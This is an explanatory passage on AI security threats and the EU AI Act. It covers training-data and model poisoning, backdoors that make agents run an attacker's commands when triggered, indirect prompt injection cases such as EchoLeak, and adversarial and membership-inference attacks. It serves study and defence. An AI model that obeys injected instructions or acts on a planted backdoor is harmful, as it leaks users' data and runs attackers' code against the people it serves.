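Neither of ENISA's lists from 2020 and 2021 includes prompt injection. The models ENISA had in mind took in pictures, measurements or text and returned a category or a number. A sentence in a patient's file might have caused such a model to return the wrong result, but the model could not have carried out an instruction in that sentence. A chatbot built on a large language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a command hidden in a document.

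Evasion is the closest entry to prompt injection on ENISA's 2021 list, but the definition does not fit well. ENISA defined evasion as finding small changes to an input that cause large changes in the output, whereas a prompt injection can be a long, readable paragraph.

In July 2023, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned that indirect prompt injection, where a web page or document that the model reads contains a hidden command, is an intrinsic weakness of language models built into applications. The European Parliament had adopted its longer list of attacks for the AI Act a month earlier.

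The danger grows when the model can act. If an attacker hides a command in an email, a chatbot that only summarises emails may write a false summary, while an agent with access to the mailbox may forward its contents. In February 2025 the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and partner agencies published *Building Trust in AI through a Cyber Risk-Based Approach*, which covers suppliers and connections between AI and other computer systems. The agencies advised organisations to map their AI supply chains and to limit a system's autonomy according to the risk.

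In August 2025 the BSI and ANSSI issued joint design principles for systems built on language models, including agents. They follow the "zero trust" approach, in which no part of a system relies on another without checking it. An email assistant built this way might have permission to read messages but need the user's approval to send one. The hidden command could still mislead the model, but the assistant could not send the files without that approval. The principles apply the JRC's argument about whole systems to a weakness that developers do not know how to remove from the model.

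By then some official bodies were describing these threats as current. CERT-EU, the service that protects the EU's own institutions, warns in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) that generative AI creates new ways to attack, which adversaries "are rapidly exploiting". The warning is about AI in security work and also covers attacks carried out with AI, so it does not measure how often AI systems are attacked. In July 2026 ENISA (2026) issued a first set of recommendations on threats that move at machine speed, which mainly concern attackers' use of AI.

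### Which threats reached the AI Act

The table compares the three early reports with the attacks named in Article 15(5).

| Threat | ENISA, 2020 | Dede and colleagues, February 2021 | ENISA, December 2021 | AI Act, Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Tampered ready-made models | Yes | As a supply-chain risk | As a source of poisoning | Named as model poisoning |
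| Inputs designed to mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named as adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Extraction of data or models | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Named as confidentiality attacks |
| Denial of service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Tampered libraries or updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Accidents and human error | Yes | Mentioned, then set aside | Yes | Not named; errors and faults are in Article 15(4) |
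| Prompt injection (BSI warning, 2023) | No | No | No | Not named |
| Hijacked agents with tools (BSI and ANSSI principles, 2025) | No | No | No | Not named |

Researchers were already using most of these categories, so the overlap does not prove that the legislators copied ENISA. The Act and ENISA's 2020 list also use "model poisoning" differently. In ENISA's list, it means replacing a genuine model file with a poisoned one. In the Act, it means tampering with pre-trained components, which is closer to the threat that ENISA called "model backdoors".

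The attacks that the Act names all exploit the trained part of a system. Tampered updates and most denial-of-service attacks can hit any software, which may be why the legislators did not list them. This does not explain why the Act also omits "sponge examples", which ENISA had described. These inputs tie up a model with slow computation, so they work only on systems that contain one. A provider may still have to guard against them, since Article 15(5) also covers attempts to alter a system's performance.

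Prompt injection is harder to classify under the Act, which describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake". If an assistant obeys a command in an email and sends the user's files to a stranger, the user would call that a mistake. This reading fits the purpose of the paragraph better than the argument a company might make, that the assistant made no mistake because its developer trained it to follow instructions.

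## Poisoning of training data and pre-trained models

Article 15 names two poisoning attacks, both of which introduce a fault into a model before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training records. In model poisoning, the attacker alters a pre-trained model that other companies build into their products. Planting text for a finished system to read is a different attack, because it does not change the model's parameters.

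### How false records change a model

The opportunities for data poisoning depend on where the developer gets the data. Developers first train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. They then fine-tune each model on smaller sets of chosen examples to turn it into an assistant. An outsider cannot easily access those examples, but an employee of the contractor that writes them can.

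The training program reduces the average loss over all the records and cannot distinguish false records from true ones. A false record that contradicts thousands of true ones has little effect. But if a hundred false records share a feature that appears nowhere else, the program can reduce their loss by fitting a rule about that feature, without increasing the loss on the other records.

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. A competitor could do this by adding wrong labels to a public dataset. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines this kind of damage by mixing gibberish into the training text of language models and testing them on clean text. The damage depended on the model's size and how far training had progressed. A developer has a fair chance of noticing such an attack because the extra errors show up in ordinary tests.

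A backdoor is harder to notice. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that follows two policies. If a certain trigger appears in the input, the model produces the behaviour the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees nothing wrong.

Researchers often describe the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem with two levels. Let D be the developer's genuine records and P the attacker's, with at most k records in P. The developer's training solves the inner problem:

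θ*(P) = the θ that minimises the average of L(f(x; θ), y) over all records in D and P

The attacker solves the outer problem:

choose P to minimise A(θ*(P))

Here A measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For an attack on general performance, A is the negative of the average loss on ordinary inputs, so A falls as the model gets worse. For a backdoor with trigger T and desired answer t, A is the average of L(f(x + T; θ*), t) plus λ times the average loss on ordinary inputs. An attacker who cares more about staying unnoticed chooses a larger λ.

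The attacker picks records that will make the developer's normal training produce the model the attacker wants. Solving this exactly would require repeating the whole training for every candidate set P, and the attacker usually knows neither D nor the training program. In practice, an attacker can write poisoned records that seem likely to work, which is roughly what researchers did in the experiments on language models described below.

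### A hundred altered loan files

Suppose a bank trains a model on 100,000 past loan files, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". An employee of the firm that digitises the files picks 100 defaulted loans, changes the outcome to "repaid" and enters the same invented job title in each. If the model learns to link that job title with repayment, anyone who later applies under it gets a good score.

The bank sets aside 20,000 randomly chosen files for testing, about 20 of which are altered. Suppose a model trained on clean data would get 18,000 of the 20,000 right, an accuracy of 90%. If the poisoned model gets 20 fewer right because of the altered files, its accuracy falls to 89.9%. The random choice of test files shifts accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points either way, so nobody would notice the drop.

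The measured accuracy may even rise, because the 20 altered test files have the same false outcome as the altered training files, so the backdoor's answers count as correct. The bank could declare an accuracy of 90% in good faith, and a customer could learn nothing about the attack from that figure.

Experiments on language models have produced similar results. In *PoisonForge* (2026), poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data changed scores on three standard benchmarks by 1.0 percentage point on average across 12 models. In 16 of the 36 comparisons, the poisoned model did slightly better than the original.

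### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data the attacker controlled, often 0.1%. This made large models seem fairly safe, because most attackers could not supply 0.1% of their training text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

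The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with half or double the usual amount of data.

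The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and extra clean text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

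The result is narrower than the headline number suggests. Gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues measured the main backdoor straight after the first stage of training and did not check whether it would survive the later stages that produce an assistant. Anthropic added in its own account that the main obstacle for attackers had been getting any text into a training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

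### Whether the number holds for real attacks

Two studies from 2026 addressed these gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on stored copies of web pages to estimate how much planted text would reach a training set if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of 181,857 pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page that planted text reaches the training set.

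An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to poison 250, and only about 6,000 of the pages tried would have comments. Software can post on that scale. But the planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly poison, so 250 pages with a short comment at the bottom may not have the same effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through all of training. They tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path can occur naturally in a user's request, so the attacker does not have to plant anything later. The researchers poisoned only the first stage of training, then trained the models on clean data for three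 more stages.

The table shows how often the finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | 250 poisoned documents | 0.1% of training text poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 92.7% |

The largest model ran the command in about half of single attempts. The 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents, roughly 2,000 times the widely cited 250. When the trigger was instead a string of rare characters, 2,500 documents still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts.

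The rule that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough also looks weaker here. With the rare characters as the trigger, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. Each rate comes from a single training run, so part of the variation may be luck. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly cautions that the 2025 study does not prove that 250 documents can teach a leading model to steal data.

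The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Those that imitated conversations with an agent succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the largest model. The 92.7% success rate came from ordinary prose, such as a technical note mentioning in passing that a certain folder calls for a certain command. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites an imitated reply more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

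It remains unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size, and they expect models at commercial scale to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues, who planted comments favouring one company over a rival, found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. At 709 million parameters, under 15% of the effect remained, compared with about 40% at 65 million. The two studies planted different behaviours, and ordinary fine-tuning may correct a general bias more readily than a rule about a folder name. Neither group tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters.

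### Downloaded models

Few companies can afford to train a large model, so many download one from a public repository such as Hugging Face and adapt it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways of tampering with such a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files, which runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the model's parameters, which malware scanners can't detect because it changes only the parameter values and adds no code.

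Poisoning a model this way is cheap. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an openly available model in about an hour for less than $100. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

The clearest public examples of poisoned parameters come from researchers. Gaperon, a family of English and French models, contains harmless triggers that its makers planted to switch the language of the answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the triggers did not work reliably in its first tests of the published versions, perhaps because the makers had planted too few examples.

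NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how, in June 2026, attackers took over publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages in a shared repository under a Red Hat name. The attack used ordinary malicious code, but model repositories also depend on publishers keeping their accounts safe. Someone with a trusted company's credentials could replace its model with a poisoned copy.

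A buyer can rarely inspect a downloaded model fully. The publisher seldom supplies all the training data, and reading the parameters does not show what they do. The buyer also cannot test every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many models exceed, allows more than 10²² triggers of five tokens. A customer who can only access the model over the internet cannot examine the parameters at all.

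### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record shows where each file or model came from and who has changed it. It would help the bank a good deal, because an auditor who suspected one job title could trace all 100 files to the same firm. The main expense of keeping such records is staff time. The records are less useful for text from the web, where an accurate record may show only that a sentence came from an anonymous comment.

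Digital signatures, which confirm who published a file, fail when the attacker holds the publisher's credentials. NSFOCUS reports that the malicious packages of June 2026 carried valid signatures.

Filters that remove suspicious records before training work best on crude poisoning. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), a language model used as a judge reliably caught the prompts from older attacks but missed triggers that read like natural language. The quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were malicious. Rewriting the text with another model removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

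A filter also has to catch nearly all poisoned documents. If 250 are enough for an attack and the filter removes 99% of them, the attacker needs to plant 25,000. That makes the attack harder, but a determined group could still do it.

Checking a suspicious batch of training data on its own can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

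According to Clarke and colleagues, training on the poisoned lists tends to link German to the task of continuing numbers, because the name and the task always occur together. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, which in their explanation makes the name the better predictor of German. Adding unrelated clean data alone did not have this effect. An auditor who trained a test model on only the 5,000 lists would have declared them harmless.

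### Searching for the trigger

A buyer who has the model's files can look for the backdoor directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that makes use of how often backdoored models reproduce their poisoned training examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs. It then picks out recurring strings and tests whether any of them changes the model's internal activity and answers as a trigger would.

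The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It requires only modest computation because it runs the model without retraining it. It detected 83% of the poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used model, compared with 77% and 42% for two rival scanners.

These backdoors were favourable cases, with short, fixed triggers and mostly fixed answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore text that only resembles the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

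Other searches produce clues more than conclusive results. On a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases about deployment first. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an engineer could still use them to guess where to look next.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that tries to identify the task an attacker has poisoned, such as summarising a certain kind of text. It identified the right task for 55 of 108 poisoned models and the wrong task for one, with no false alarms on 12 clean models. A variant that used random sampling found 59 but also flagged three of the clean models. Because the audit misses about half the poisoned models, a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned.

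### Retraining

If the developer knows which records are false, retraining the model from scratch without them removes their influence. This might take an afternoon for the bank's loan model. For a large language model, the developer would have to pay for the whole training again, and a company that downloaded the model cannot retrain it this way.

The less expensive option is to continue training the model on clean data, but the results are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that switched the language from English to German faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. In Hu and colleagues' agent, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Earlier work on backdoored models, which Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, found that training a model against attacks could make its backdoor harder to detect.

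*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two specialised removal methods did not reliably remove a backdoor hidden in the part of the model that converts words into numbers. Removal is easier when the defender already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* traced the internal features that Gaperon's triggers activated and found that switching some of them off suppressed the change of language.

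Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the finished agent can do. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor works only if the computer runs the attacker's command, so isolating the agent or requiring a person to approve its commands could stop the attack. They did not test these controls. The bank has no such command to block, because a loan approved through the backdoor looks like any other approval. The bank might discover the fraud only months later, when borrowers with the same odd job title stop paying.

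## Attacks on AI systems in use: misleading inputs and extraction of data

An attacker who cannot poison a model can still attack the finished system, either by giving it an input that leads to a wrong or harmful result or by extracting secret information from its answers. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so even a hospital that buys a cleanly trained model is exposed to both.

### The worst-case loss

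An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, such as the mole photograph in which a dishonest clinic altered a few pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the most damage that such inputs could do. For the mole classifier, their formula becomes:

R(θ) = average over all (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

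As before, x is the picture, y its correct label, f(x; θ) the score from the model with parameters θ, and L the loss. The rest of the formula reads as follows:

- δ is the attacker's change, with one number for each number in x.
- S is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- "max" picks the change in S that causes the largest loss.
- R(θ) is the average of these largest losses over all pictures.

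In research on images, S usually contains every change that alters each colour value by no more than a fixed limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker may alter all 150,528 values by up to 8, up or down, and most people would not notice. A sticker on a road sign falls outside S because it changes a few values by a large amount.

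Ordinary training reduces the average loss on unaltered pictures. In adversarial training, the program searches for a change to each picture that increases the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered version. This takes much more computing, since every step includes a search. Mądry and colleagues also found that resisting strong attacks required a significantly larger network than classifying unaltered pictures correctly.

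### Robust accuracy and certificates

Suppose a tester has 1,000 pictures and the model classifies 950 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 95%. The tester then runs an attack on every picture, and the model still classifies 620 correctly, a robust accuracy of 62%. The attack made the model misclassify 330 of the 950 pictures it initially got right, or about 35%. The 50 pictures it got wrong from the start count as failures in both tests, because an attacker does not need to alter them.

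The 62% applies only to the attack the tester ran. The formula uses the largest possible loss, which an attack may not find. If a second attack makes the model misclassify another 70 pictures, robust accuracy falls to 55%, although the model has not changed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether their attack was missing much more damaging inputs. For several pictures, they repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points and nearly always reached similar losses. This suggests that attacks of the same type would rarely find anything much worse, though the researchers could not rule out isolated exceptions. Attacks were less effective without access to the model's parameters. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, their model was 46% accurate against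 the strongest attackers, who had that access, and over 64% accurate against attackers without it.

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no change in S can alter the model's answer for a given picture. One method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each number inside the model could take as the input varies within the limit. If the lowest value calculated for the "suspicious" score is above the cut-off, no allowed change can alter the answer.

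The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the method fails to certify some pictures that are safe. If it certified 450 of the 620 correct answers, the true worst-case accuracy would lie between 45% and 62%. Another method adds random noise to many copies of the picture and uses the model's most common answer. It suits larger models, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and each answer requires many runs of the model.

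A certificate covers only the changes in S. A model certified against changes of up to 8 in each colour value may still fail when someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the sign. The certificate proves that the model's answer will stay the same under the changes in S, but not that it is correct.

### The cost in accuracy

Models trained to resist attack tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy in 186 adversarially trained models. The last column of the table compares these models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design.

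| Test | Largest allowed change | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 8 per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | Limit on the total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 8 per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 4 per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

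About half the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the mean loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The ImageNet figure may be too low, since Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary models trained using older methods, which made them less accurate than newer versions. The most robust model in the first row of the table correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack. The second figure is well above the 46% achieved in 2017, although the two results were measured with different attacks.

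Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy. Some argue that it must, because many of the faint patterns that help a model classify ordinary pictures are ones an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. A robust model has to ignore these patterns, so it has less information to use. Others reply that pictures of cats differ from pictures of dogs by far more than the change an attacker is allowed to make, so a rule that is both accurate and robust should exist. They attribute the loss of accuracy to too little data or poor training methods.

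Bunzel found some support for the second view. The gap has narrowed over the years, and two of the robust models beat their ordinary counterparts by about 0.4 points each. But a survey of existing models cannot show what a better training method might achieve, and anyone who buys a model today still has to expect some loss.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the model with 95% clean and 62% robust accuracy is compared with an ordinary model that gets 99% of unaltered pictures right and every attacked picture wrong. If attackers alter a share a of the pictures, the robust model's error rate is 5% × (1 − a) + 38% × a, and the ordinary model's is 1% × (1 − a) + 100% × a. The two rates are equal when a is about 6%, and below that share the robust model makes more mistakes overall.

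This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A missed stop sign can kill someone, so a carmaker might accept the loss of accuracy even if attacks were very rare. The insurer that suspects fraud could instead require photographs from a sealed camera, which would not make the classifier less accurate.

### Prompt injection

The worst-case formula does not work well for language models, because it needs a set S of allowed changes to an original input. An attacker who alters a photograph is limited by the need to keep it looking genuine. But someone who writes to an email assistant can choose every word of the message, so there is no original input it must resemble and no obvious set of changes for a certificate to cover.

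In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that divert the system from its intended use, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to ignore its price list. Ordinary persuasion may be enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. According to the paper, users could easily manipulate the agent's decisions in this and earlier trials. It is debatable whether such a user is an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15.

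In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in an email or web page that the system reads. The user is usually the victim and may never see the instructions.

Both attacks work because of how a language model processes text. It calculates a probability for the next token from all the tokens before it:

p(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ; θ)

The developer's instructions might take up the first 300 tokens, the user's request the next 20 and an email the 600 after that. The model processes all 920 with the same parameters. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train the model to give priority to the developer's instructions. But the markers are tokens too, and the right wording can sometimes overcome the strong tendency that training creates.

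Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that this remedy does not work for language models, because they inherently do not distinguish instructions from data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

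Developers can still make injection harder. The NCSC mentions filters that detect injections, training that favours instructions over data, and labels that mark which text is data. Defences of all kinds often fail against attackers who adapt to them. The agency therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that a stranger can trick into misusing its powers. On this view, the most important decision is which powers to give the model. SecurityBrief UK reports that the NCSC advises organisations to control which internal systems a model can reach and which actions it can trigger.

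Attacks can do more harm when an AI system has tools, since a hijacked agent can send files or money, while a chatbot can only mislead its reader. Memory makes the attack last longer, because a note that an assistant saves from a malicious document may affect its work weeks later, after the user has forgotten the document. Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, likewise conclude that memory and added components give attackers more opportunities.

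Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose protection in layers: limits on who can use the system, filters before and after the model, training of the model, and checks on what happens to its output. They expect some attacks to succeed anyway, so they also want developers to monitor the system and update its defences. They count any input that leads to unintended output as an attack, even if the user meant no harm. Many of these unintentional cases would be robustness problems under Article 15 of the AI Act.

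The AI Act is also poorly suited to later changes in an agent's tools. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act, written before agents were in wide use, assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. A company might test an assistant that only summarises documents, then connect it to staff mailboxes two months later. The model would be the same, but a successful injection could now do far more harm. Many agents are not high-risk systems in any case, so Article 15 would not apply to them.

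### EchoLeak

The best-documented case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to collect confidential information from elsewhere in the company and pass it to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.

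Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* traces the damage to a combination of features: Copilot read mail from strangers, had access to internal files, followed instructions in the text it retrieved and could send data out. Removing any one of these would have blocked the attack. A company could, for instance, stop the assistant from contacting outside addresses while it works with confidential files.

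EchoLeak showed that attackers could have stolen data through a widely used Microsoft product, but Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers. ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, is also evidence of a possible attack rather than a known theft. The data would have left from OpenAI's own computers, so the victim's security software might have recorded nothing.

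### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the company Gray Swan AI, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025 and have successors, so the rates do not describe the best models of December 2026.

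Even if each attempt had only a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails once may keep failing, and one that works may work on thousands of users of the same model. An attack that works on one model will not necessarily work on others. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a Chinese model, but failed against every closed commercial model in the competition.

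*INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives a much higher average. Across its models, without added defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language model judge and 15.4% according to fixed rules. The models include old and small ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so the average is a poor guide to how often attacks on leading models succeed. The difference between the two figures also shows how much a success rate depends on the definition of success.

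The benchmark also measured how often the agents finished their ordinary tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 77.5% of them without an attack and 62.6% with one, as judged by the language model. The drop, which a company would miss if it counted only stolen files, comes partly from successful hijackings, but an injection can also distract an agent that does not follow it.

### Inferring who was in the training data

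In a confidentiality attack, the attacker uses a system's answers to learn about its training data or its model. One kind is membership inference, in which the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. Models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so the mole classifier's unusually high scores revealed that it had been trained on the record of a clinic's patient.

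Suppose an attack flags 80 of 1,000 people whose photographs were in the training data and 10 of 1,000 whose photographs were not. Of its 90 flags, 80 are correct, or 89%, but it misses the other 920 members. If a tester counted the absence of a flag as "not a member", the attack would be right for 1,070 of the 2,000 people, or 53.5%. That is barely better than tossing a coin, yet the attacker can be fairly sure that a flagged person's photographs were in the training data.

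The 89% also depends on the two groups being the same size. In a whole town, most people have never been to the clinic, so the same attack would wrongly flag far more people.

| People tested | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members and 1,000 others | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 1,000 members and 99,000 others | 80 | 990 | 7% |

Developers can limit the attack with differential privacy, a way of training that adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one person's record, and let M be the training program. The method guarantees, for every set O of possible models:

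P(M(D) is in O) ≤ eᵇ × P(M(D′) is in O)

The number b is the privacy budget, and a smaller b gives more protection. Under the guarantee, an attack can flag members at most eᵇ times as often as non-members. In the example, the attack flags members eight times as often. With b = 1, the ratio could be at most 2.7. An attack that flagged 10 of 1,000 non-members would then flag at most about 27 of 1,000 members, and at most 73% of its flags would be correct. This protection again reduces accuracy, because the noise also hides some genuine patterns.

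### Reconstructing data and copying models

Reconstruction goes further than membership inference because the attacker recovers information they did not have before. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text, which may include names and telephone numbers, and this can happen without an attack. From an image classifier, an attacker may recover an approximate picture of what the model has learned about one category. If each category is a person, as in face recognition, that picture may resemble someone's face. For the mole classifier, it would more likely be a blurred average of many moles.

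In model copying, the attacker collects many of a system's answers and uses them to train a similar model. This does not require stealing the parameter file, which is a separate danger for the most capable models. The provider loses part of its investment in data and training. A copy can also help with other attacks. For example, a fraudster can test any number of altered photographs on it without the provider noticing, and some that fool the copy will also fool the original.

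A provider can make all of these attacks harder by revealing less in each answer. If the mole classifier returned only "benign" or "suspicious" instead of a score with six decimal places, an attacker would need many more queries to learn the same amount. The provider could also limit how many queries each customer may send. But a doctor may want the score to tell a borderline case from a clear one. Neither measure helps once someone has the model's file.

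### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. If an attacker can recover personal data from a model, the GDPR may apply to the model itself. The Irish data protection authority raised this question with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

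The Opinion sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough if a few people with unusual records are easy to identify.

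Some models cannot pass, such as the EDPB's example of a model trained on one person's recordings to imitate their voice. For other models, the result may depend on who has access. A hospital that lets only its own staff use the mole classifier faces fewer possible attackers than one that publishes the model file, so an authority may accept less testing from the first hospital.

The EDPB lists attacks that a developer could test for, including membership inference and reconstruction, but warns that passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. Robust accuracy has the same limitation. The Opinion also mentions differential privacy, whose guarantee does not depend on any particular attack. If the documents do not convince the authority that the developer's measures were effective, the authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

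Whether a model is anonymous also matters to a company that uses someone else's model. If it is not anonymous, the company should check whether the developer obtained and used the training data lawfully. If it is anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its use, even if the developer broke the law in training it.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which updates the general test for anonymity, and took comments until 30 October. Under the draft, the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what else each knows or can find out. This matters for membership inference because the attacker must already have the person's record. A stranger is unlikely to have a photograph of a patient's mole, but a former partner or a dishonest employee might.

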